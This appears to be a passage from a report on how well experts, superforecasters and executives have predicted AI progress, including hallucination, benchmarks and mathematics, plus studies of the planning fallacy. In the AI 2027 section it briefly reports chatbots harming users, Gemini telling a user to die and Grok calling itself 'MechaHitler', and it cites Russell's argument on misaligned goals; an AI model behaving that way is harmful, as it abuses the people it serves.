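The 2016 and 2022 surveys included 32 specific milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In 2023 Alexander worked out which of them AI had reached and compared the dates with the years by which researchers had given a 50% chance of success. The table shows some of these milestones, with the last row updated.

| Milestone | 50% year in the 2016 survey | 50% year in the 2022 survey | Year achieved |
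|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
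| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 at the latest |

By Alexander's count, the researchers in the 2016 survey had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, which is what a 50% forecast should produce. Only one outcome, for Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% intervals. But about half of the milestones were still undecided in 2023. The survey's date for one of these, about theorems, has since proved about forty years too late.

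The researchers' predictions in the 2022 survey were much worse. Nine milestones were reached, all before the year by which the researchers had given them a 50% chance. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so early.

This lopsided score is partly due to the timing of the review. In the 2022 survey, the earliest year by which researchers gave any milestone a 50% chance of arriving was 2024, so no prediction could have proved too optimistic by 2023. But if the forecasts were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever arrive before the date by which researchers gave them a 10% chance, and eight did so within a year. The eight weren't independent, because ChatGPT alone accounted for five. It came out about three months after the survey, and researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

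AI had already reached the other three milestones before the researchers answered. For example, a program had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the researchers predicted that this would happen in 2027. Some may have assumed that the survey asked only about milestones AI hadn't yet reached. But the researchers did no better on the milestones that ChatGPT was about to reach, so that assumption can't fully explain their errors.

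Alexander thinks the two surveys may differ less than their scores suggest. If researchers call any moderately hard task "about six years away," they will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If AI does the task in 2023, the first answer is off by one year and the second by five, although both came from the same habit. In the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later. That is halfway between a real forecast, which would not move without new evidence, and a habitual answer of "six years away," which would move by six years.

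The researchers were also bad at predicting the order in which AI would reach the milestones. The correlation between their predicted order and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. This is a reason to doubt forecasts of which safety problems will be solved first, even when they come from specialists.

One milestone in the table, answering easily searched factual questions better than an expert, is closely related to hallucination. Alexander's judges decided that ChatGPT met it in 2022. Two years later, OpenAI's GPT-4o still got more than half of the SimpleQA questions wrong. SimpleQA is a harder test, but a reader who knew only that AI had met the milestone would have badly overestimated how reliable chatbots were on facts.

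### Coding and mathematics since 2023

The 2023 survey added tasks that were closer to what the best AI systems could already do. Researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and the same chance of being able to download and fine-tune a language model without help by then. Both forecasts were too late, because coding agents could do this kind of work by 2026.

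The error was far larger in mathematics. In 2023 researchers expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million award. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the median answer in December 2024 as about 2054. If AI Impacts calculated the two figures in the same way, researchers had become slightly more pessimistic. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, the month AI Impacts published the survey, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

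That forecast was less than two years old and was off by 28 years. The error is slightly larger under the survey's own definition, because AI Impacts counts a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. A laboratory's success in the autumn of 2026 therefore means the task was feasible by about the autumn of 2025, less than a year after the researchers answered.

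Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few individuals who foresaw the advance, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, who had offered to bet against Mustafa Suleyman's prediction about hallucination, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy." Marcus had good reason to doubt that models would soon stop making things up, but he was wrong to apply the same skepticism to mathematics. A forecaster's record on one kind of AI problem may be a poor guide to their forecasts on another, even when both concern the same models.

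The surveys may have been unusually inaccurate about mathematics. Researchers expected the mathematics task to take longer than any other in the 2023 survey, which left more room to overestimate the wait. The result is still strong evidence against the idea that researchers in general exaggerate how fast AI will improve.

### Whether anyone has asked about safety

AI Impacts has mostly asked about safety in terms of risk and priority, not dates. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) came closest to asking when a safety problem would be solved. It asked researchers how likely it was that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the AI would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way people could understand.

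The survey took place in October 2023, and the question covered the next four to five years, the same horizon as the test case about hallucination. Of 912 researchers, 20% thought success likely or very likely, 20% gave it roughly even odds, and 40% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. The published figures add up to only 80%, so some answers are missing. Few of the researchers shared the confidence that executives were expressing about hallucination at around the same time.

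Nobody can score these answers until 2028, and scoring them may be difficult even then. A chatbot can already fluently explain why it chose an answer, and Alexander's judges counted ChatGPT as able to explain an AI's moves in a computer game. But a convincing explanation doesn't necessarily describe what happened inside the model. Someone would have to check it against the model's internal workings, which is the kind of interpretability work that Dario Amodei hopes will reliably detect most problems by 2027.

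AI Impacts also presented an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that highly capable AI may pursue goals that don't match human values. It asked researchers how hard this problem was compared with others in AI. About 57% said it was harder or much harder, and 13% said it was easier or much easier. These answers are weak evidence that the problem will take a long time to solve, because the same community could hardly rank 32 far more concrete tasks by how soon AI would do them.

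There are too few AI safety questions with dates attached, and Sarma and colleagues find that even for general AI progress, the field lacks resolved forecasts with which to check anyone's calibration. AI Impacts could partly fill the gap for safety problems by adding two or three milestones with numerical thresholds to its next survey, such as a maximum rate of false answers on new questions.

### Which way the errors run

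The famous early predictions expected milestones too soon, often by decades, while recent surveys have mostly expected them too late. Progress has changed, since computing power and investment are far greater than in Simon's day. The forecasters also differ. Simon, Newell and Minsky were describing the promise of their own field, and people remember their predictions because they failed. AI Impacts invites thousands of researchers to take its surveys, most of whom have no particular reason to make a bold claim, and it publishes their answers whether or not they are striking.

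Experts have missed by decades in both directions, so a forecaster can't correct their predictions by always adding or always subtracting years. These misses are a reason to widen the range around a predicted date, but not to move its center.

Recent surveys show that researchers have been underestimating AI, but this doesn't necessarily support the four-to-five-year claim about hallucination, because progress since 2022 suggests that reliability doesn't always improve in step with capability. Researchers underestimated AI in coding and mathematics during those years, while Altman, Suleyman and Habib overestimated its factual accuracy, at least in the stricter senses of "solved." The comparison is imperfect because the predictions about accuracy came from executives and the others from ordinary researchers. Still, a model doing mathematics can discard a hundred failed attempts and keep the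 one proof that a computer has checked, whereas a chatbot answering a question about someone's birthday usually has no such check.

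## Forecasting tournaments and scored forecasts of AI progress

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed were often predicting events decades away. Forecasting tournaments usually cover the next few years, and the organizers write the resolution criteria before anyone answers. This makes tournaments the best evidence on how well people forecast AI over short horizons, though nearly all the questions are about AI's capabilities rather than its safety.

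### Four benchmarks, forecast in 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check the group's 90% prediction intervals as well as its central forecasts. The table shows the results for June 2022.

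| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (high school mathematics contests) | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy (adversarial robustness) | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

If the intervals had been well calibrated and the four results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. But MATH and MMLU both test language models, so the results were not fully independent, and the evidence of poor calibration is weaker than that figure suggests.

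The low forecast for MATH had looked reasonable. The best model scored about 7% when the benchmark came out in January 2021, as AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra and journalist Kelsey Piper recall on their blog Planned Obsolescence. The benchmark's creators had warned that larger models alone would not bring substantial progress.

The contest had weaknesses that may explain some of the error. The prize money averaged about $20 per forecaster for each question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought wider ranges might have covered the MMLU result but probably not the MATH one. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, which did not have this limit. The group gave only about a one in four chance that the score would be above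 50.3% in 2026, but a model reached that score in 2022.

Timing also had a large effect. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts fell due and raised the record from about 7%. If it had come out a day later, the forecasters' 12.7% would have been too high.

The forecasters were too pessimistic about MATH, whatever the exact date. They had predicted 21% for June 2023, 31% for June 2024 and 52% for June 2025. The actual score in June 2023 was 69.6%, well above even their June 2025 forecast. By 2025 the best models scored over 97% on a 500-question subset of the benchmark.

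### The second round

In the summer of 2022, Hypermind's forecasters made a second set of predictions, this time for June 2023. Their central forecast for MMLU was 72.5% when Steinhardt publicly called it too low, pointing out that combining the strengths of two existing models would give about 74%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%, far outside the forecasters' range.

Steinhardt made his own forecasts in this round and did much better. He had given a 41% chance that the MATH score would be lower than it turned out to be, and a 66% chance of the same for MMLU, so both results were near the middle of his ranges. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better still. Two results are too few to establish anyone's calibration. Steinhardt was also grading a contest he had joined, though he had published his forecasts and reasoning a year in advance.

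His reasoning for MATH is a good example of the inside view. He listed ways models might improve, such as training on more mathematics and better prompts for step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how many points each would add. Most of these improvements happened, though he forgot that newer models would also be trained on more data in general. Raza Habib gave a technical reason for thinking that hallucination would be solved within a year, but he never estimated how much of the error his proposed fix would remove or how long developers would need to apply it.

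In 2022 Steinhardt thought, based partly on casual conversations, that AI researchers underestimated progress even more than Hypermind's forecasters did. He changed his mind a year later, after finding that experts who had given formal, numerical forecasts with a small financial incentive had done fairly well. Executives' predictions about hallucination are closer to casual conversation than to formal forecasts, since most came from interviews and social media posts.

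### How much one robustness benchmark can show

Adversarial robustness was the only one of the four benchmarks to fall short of its June 2022 forecast. This is very weak evidence that safety was lagging behind capabilities, though some writers on AI safety cited it as a sign of that. The score was 3.8 points below the forecast and inside the forecast's interval. If one of the four was going to fall short for reasons unrelated to safety, there was a one in four chance that it would be this one.

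The later scores are more informative. The record on RobustBench didn't pass the level forecast for June 2022 until 2023, and in June 2025 it was 73.7%, only 3.3 points above that forecast. But this is one benchmark of tiny photographs, in a field that many researchers had left to work on language models. Forecasters may also have overestimated progress on other safety problems, but this contest can't show that they did.

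### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In a larger tournament between June and October 2022, 169 people forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people selected for an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. Participants tried to persuade each other where they disagreed, and could then revise their forecasts.

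By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the eventual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
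| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress on all four questions, but they overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50.

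On all of these questions the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts' optimism may therefore reflect real knowledge in one field and excessive hope in another. Forecasters can't tell from the AI results alone which applies to AI safety.

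Individual participants, including the superforecasters, did no better than the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or things that change slowly.

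Assuming no change would also have worked well for hallucination, at least in the strictest sense of "solved." Anyone who has predicted each year since 2023 that nobody would eliminate it that year has been right. But Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, explains why such a record can mislead. An event with a 2% chance of happening each year will take fifty years on average, and until it happens, a forecaster who says 0% every year will score better than one who correctly says 2%. Sempere suspects that many good forecasters have adapted to a period of slow technological change.

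Forecasts of AI progress also depend on which superforecasters are chosen. Sempere, a member of Samotsvety, describes that group as relatively bullish about AI transforming the world, while the forecasters chosen for the persuasion tournament were more bearish. The two groups differed on AI even though both had good records on other subjects.

### Forecasts for a single year

The website AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of them with some professional or academic experience in AI. They were not typical of the field. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and most of those with AI experience had been in the field for five years or less. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyze the results.

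| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (expert baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software fixes | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
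| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exactly right, and one of the others was too high. The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, even though the forecasters were unusually bullish about AI. The starting figure they saw was out of date, but that explains only part of the error. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion.

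The survey also had four questions closer to safety, about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. For three of them, the median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. The respondents showed no skill on these questions, unlike on the benchmark questions, but three questions are too few to judge them.

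Nobody could score the fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. A forecast that relies on a company's own safety rating can become impossible to score in the same way.

### AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might automate AI research and then greatly surpass people within a few years. Early in 2026, the group compared its predictions for 2025 with events and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). At that pace, progress expected to take a year would take about eighteen months.

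The pace depends on how the group combined its 15 numerical predictions. The mean of the individual results is 75% and the median is 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, so the group preferred to average by category to keep computing power from dominating. It also found that a graph in the original scenario contained an error. Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI could handle was at 66% of the pace on that graph, but slightly ahead of a corrected version.

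The errors went in both directions. The group expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. Progress has since moved somewhat closer to the scenario's pace. Todd cites a later estimate from the group that it has been 70% to 90% as fast.

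He also points out that the scenario shows the path its writers thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. This is normal when a project could finish slightly early or very late. If a job is most likely to take four years, can't take less than three, and has a substantial chance of taking ten or more, it will usually take longer than four. An executive who says "four to five years" may also be describing the most likely case, without meaning that the work has at least a 50% chance of being finished by then.

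*AI 2027* also predicted that 2025 would have no safety incidents as extreme as some in 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler." The AI Futures Project lists this as a possible counterexample but is unsure how far it counts, because the prediction excluded incidents that users deliberately provoked. Any prediction that a kind of misbehavior will end is likely to lead to similar disputes, because someone has to decide which cases count.

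### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra made ten forecasts about what AI could do by the end of the year. In each of five areas, she chose one task that she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing and a harder one that she gave it about a 20% chance of doing. She scored the forecasts in August on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

| Area | 80% forecast | By mid-August | 20% forecast | By mid-August |
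|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player with 50 hours of practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not met |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour game | Probably met | Make a ten-hour game as good as an admired one | Not met |
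| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguable |

If Cotra was well calibrated, about four of the 80% forecasts and one of the 20% forecasts should come true by December 31. With more than four months left, two or three of the 80% forecasts and perhaps one of the 20% forecasts had come true. These counts are compatible with good calibration, although more successes by December could show that she was too cautious. Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, and by March a separate forecast about software tasks looked too low.

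She warns that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. AI exceeded her expectations most in mathematics, but it was nowhere near able to organize a wedding, which requires months of reliable judgment and dealings with other people. Avoiding false statements across every kind of question may be more like organizing a wedding, because success depends on what happens in many different situations.

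### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts. In *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered questions about AI in science between August 18 and September 15, 2025.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about a year after the forecast, according to Todd.

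If that result holds, the experts' answer was fairly good as a yes-or-no forecast, with a Brier score of 0.16, but much less impressive on timing. If they thought the chance was the same every year, 60% over about fifteen years implies roughly 6% a year. A forecast with a distant deadline can be correct even if the actual date would have astonished the forecaster.

Murphy and colleagues found that most of the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies expected, who were saying that superintelligence was imminent. The panel also expected slower progress on FrontierMath than AI Digest's respondents did. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and was more bullish than most of its members, predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026. AI Digest's respondents had predicted 40% by the end of 2025 and were right.

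In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute described the first time it had repeated an earlier question. Repeating questions helps to show whether the panel keeps revising its views in the same direction.

### Eighteen months of forecasts, by group

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from several groups with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests assuming that what they say will happen in six months will take six to 18 months.

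The errors in forecasts of AI capabilities were often large. Todd had predicted that FrontierMath scores would reach 32% by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he had predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and the best model reached 53% a year before that. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion by July. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on employment or economic output by then.

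Todd chose which questions to count, and he gives most space to mathematics, coding and revenue, where progress was unusually fast. His review covers 18 months, so he also couldn't have seen a prediction come true after three years. The upper end of his rule is therefore about as long as the longest delay he could have observed, and predictions that take much longer would only appear as not having come true yet.

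Some bold public predictions fared worse than the rule implies. *2025 in AI predictions* gives a rating of "mostly false" to Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and "false" to Aidan McLau's 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. If the apparent solution of September 2026 holds, McLau was wrong about the year but far closer than the surveyed researchers whose median answer was about 2054.

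Multiplying the four-to-five-year claim by the same factor of one to three gives a range of four to fifteen years. But Todd's rule comes from predictions about capabilities over much shorter periods, and nobody has tested it on safety problems, so it can't show that a fix for hallucination will arrive within fifteen years, or at all.

### Bias and overprecision

Overprecision is the habit of giving ranges that are too narrow, and forecasters can correct it by widening them. It is separate from bias, which is a tendency to miss in the same direction, such as by expecting progress to be slower than it is. Correcting bias requires moving the center of the range.

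Forecasts of AI benchmarks since 2021 show clear signs of bias. Hypermind's forecasters underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU in 2022, and both groups in the persuasion tournament underestimated the results on all four AI questions in the table. For MATH in 2025, Hypermind's range was roughly 40% to 60%. A range twice as wide around the same center, 30% to 70%, would still have missed a score above 90%.

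*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzed 69 questions from a tournament that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto found no evidence of bias across all the questions together. He doubts that some of the non-benchmark measures are very informative about AI, since the computing questions included supercomputers that scientists mostly use for simulations.

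In the same tournament, forecasters who had no overall bias were still overprecise, or too sure of themselves, when they overestimated progress. When a forecast was too optimistic, the result fell below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. With well-calibrated forecasts, results should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

Forecasts can show overprecision before the answers are known. In late 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked his readers for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question was how the best AI system would rank against human participants in a programming contest. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found that no possible answer lay inside more than half of the readers' intervals, so at least half of the intervals must be wrong whatever the result.

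For example, if half the readers say 40% to 60% and the other half say 80% to 95%, a result of 50% makes the second group wrong, 90% makes the first group wrong, and 70% makes everyone wrong. A single question doesn't prove that each reader is badly calibrated, because even calibrated people can be wrong together once. But Carlini found overconfidence across all the questions, both among people who expected AI to take everyone's jobs and among those who thought it was a fad.

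The experts on the LEAP panel disagreed a great deal too. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the other half to the uncertainty each expert expressed. Someone who consults one expert sees only that expert's uncertainty, so their range may be too narrow even if the expert answered honestly.

### What carries over to a safety problem

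Benchmark scores are unusually easy to forecast. A benchmark's questions usually stay the same, and developers report new scores every few months, so forecasters can extend the trend. Epoch AI suggests that AI Digest's respondents did worse at predicting AI's real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

Part of the hallucination problem can be forecast in the same way. People could predict the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience at the end of 2027, give a 90% interval, and find out a year later whether they were right. They would have to count only models that give a minimum number of correct answers, and Artificial Analysis would have to keep the test unchanged.

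Todd's main lesson from his own errors was that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Error rates may work similarly. Cutting false answers from 1% to 0.1% would look tiny on an ordinary graph, but it could take as much work as cutting them from 10% to 1%.

Predicting when a score will cross a threshold is harder than predicting next year's score, because a small change in the pace of progress moves the date a lot. The rate of false answers on AA-Omniscience still has to fall about 46-fold to meet the example criteria for the four-to-five-year claim. That would take a little under two years at the recent pace of one halving every four months, but about five and a half years at one halving a year. For the claim to be right, the rate would have to halve roughly every nine to eleven months, and a single year of measurements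 is not enough to justify such a narrow range.

A prediction that hallucination will be "solved" is harder to score than a prediction of a benchmark result, because people can disagree about the threshold and about which errors count, as they did with Suleyman's prediction. If "solved" means that models never hallucinate, even a long decline in the error rate can't show when it will reach zero. Forecasters' recent tendency to underestimate benchmark scores is therefore a reason to expect measured hallucination rates to fall faster than they predict, but only a weak reason to expect an early end to all hallucination.

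A good record on short-term questions may not show who will forecast well over longer periods. In the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those for less than a year, but this may not hold for forecasts four to five years ahead. Hypermind's 2021 forecast of MATH scores for June 2025, one of the few to look nearly four years ahead, was about 45 points too low.

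## Experiments on overconfidence and time estimates

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's benchmark scores, but people tend to overestimate how quickly they will finish their own work. Psychologists have studied this second error since the 1970s, mostly with tasks that take days or weeks, so they could compare hundreds of estimates with actual completion times.

### The planning fallacy

Kahneman and Tversky, in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977, better known in its 1979 journal version), used the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, even when their earlier projects ran late. They blame the inside view, in which people forecast from the details of the plan itself. A building goes up on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. If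 a plan has five independent steps and each is 80% likely to go smoothly, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%. Adding some slack rarely helps enough, because people start from the original estimate and adjust it too little.

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were finishing their honors theses to predict when they would submit. Each student then gave one date assuming everything went as well as it could and another assuming everything went as badly as it could.

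| Estimate | Average prediction | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 11% |
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 30% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 49% |

The students actually took 55.5 days on average, a week longer than their average worst-case estimate. This average excludes four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.

Students who expected to take longer still usually did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. The surveyed AI researchers did much worse at predicting the order of AI milestones, but the students had an easier task, since their theses were nearly done and they could see what was left. Multiplying the students' best guesses by 1.6 would have made them correct on average.

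The students expected to meet the dates they gave, rather than just hoping to. In a second experiment, they were 74% sure on average of finishing a piece of academic work by their date, but 37% did. In a third, they were 84% sure, but 44% did. Telling some of them that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference. Later researchers have found the same bias in personal, academic and paid work, according to *Backward planning*.

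### Why people set their own delays aside

Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while they made their predictions. Roughly 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work. Only 3% were about what might go wrong, and 1% were about problems they had faced before.

When asked, most of the students could remember missing a predicted date. But they gave more temporary and specific reasons for their own delays than for a friend's. Someone who doesn't finish a weekend's work because the in-laws visited may reasonably expect to do better when the in-laws are away. That explanation can be true and still lead to a bad forecast, because the next weekend may bring a different interruption.

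In another experiment, students predicted when they would finish a one-hour computer assignment due in one or two weeks. One group only made predictions. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar work. A third group did the same, but also worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern and described how that could happen.

| What students did before predicting | Predicted | Actual | Finished on time | Average error in either direction |
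|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Recalled it and applied it to this task | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 60% | 1.9 days |

Remembering past delays removed the bias in students' predictions only when they connected those delays to the new task. The bias disappeared because more predictions were now too late, which balanced those that were too early, but the predictions were no more accurate. Similarly, someone who adds years to an executive's predicted date for the end of AI hallucination may remove a bias without getting closer to the right year.

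Buehler and colleagues then asked other students to predict when the students in the no-reminder group would finish. These observers guessed 8.5 days on average, but the true figure was 6.8. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the person's past record, compared with 2% of the students doing the work. But the students finished this assignment earlier than they said they usually did, so their past records were misleading.

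The essay *Planning Fallacy* advises asking an experienced outsider how long similar projects took and accepting the answer, however long it sounds. The observers' results only partly support this advice. They avoided the optimism but were no more accurate, although they had no special experience with such assignments. A critic who expects hallucination to last for decades because the early deadlines passed could be too pessimistic, as the observers were.

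### How often ranges miss

Kahneman and Tversky also reviewed studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answer. The answer should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but it typically did so more than 25% of the time. People were more overconfident when they knew less. When they estimated the distance from New Delhi to Peking, 28% of their ranges missed the answer, compared with 15% for London to Tel Aviv, which is about as far. They gave wider ranges for the less familiar distance, but not wide enough to make up for knowing less about it.

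People's 90% confidence ranges are also far too narrow. *Overconfidence: It Depends on How, What, and Whom You Ask* (Joshua Klayman, Jack Soll and colleagues, 1999) found that fewer than half contained the right answer.

Professionals make the same mistake in their own fields. Software researcher Magne Jørgensen found that developers' 90% ranges for the effort a job will need usually contain the actual figure only 60% to 70% of the time. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,000 stock market forecasts from finance executives. The executives' 80% ranges for the next year's return contained the actual return only 36% of the time. Many of these forecasts covered the same period, so they are much weaker evidence than 13,000 independent ones. But the executives could have given wider ranges by looking at how much past returns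 had varied.

Kahneman and Tversky suggest several reasons why people give ranges that are too narrow. People usually think of a best guess first, which pulls both ends of the range toward it. They also tend to assume normal conditions without saying so. An engineer who gives a range for fixing a safety problem may be assuming that the team will keep its staff and computing power, which OpenAI's superalignment team did not.

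The bias is smaller when people give a probability instead of a range. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, found much less overconfidence when people chose between two answers and said how sure they were. For software projects, Jørgensen recommends that managers name a limit, such as 50% more effort than planned, and ask how likely the project is to exceed it, instead of asking for a 90% range. Developers at two companies gave more realistic answers to this kind of question. For hallucination, an interviewer could ask how likely it is that every model will still fail a particular test at the end of 2031.

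This does not fully solve the problem. The students who gave a 74% probability of finishing on time should have given half that.

### Why people underestimate steady doubling

Exponential growth bias makes people expect too little, unlike the planning fallacy, which makes them expect too much too soon. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a quantity growing by a constant percentage and asked them to extend the series. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

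Later researchers found the bias outside the laboratory. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, linked it to borrowing more and saving less, since people with the bias underestimate compound interest. Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast (2020) found that Americans underestimated how fast the coronavirus would spread.

The same person can be too pessimistic about a benchmark and too optimistic about a repair. Suppose an engineer always expects next year's change to equal last year's. The longest task that an AI system can complete has doubled each year, from one hour to two to four. The engineer adds two hours a year and predicts 12 hours in four years. If the length keeps doubling, it will reach 64 hours.

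Suppose the system's rate of false answers has fallen from 32% to 16% and then to 8%. The engineer subtracts another eight points and predicts that the problem will be gone in a year. If the rate keeps halving every year, it will be 4% after a year and take more than six years to fall below 0.1%. The planning fallacy can make the prediction even more optimistic, because the engineer may also expect the work behind each halving to go smoothly.

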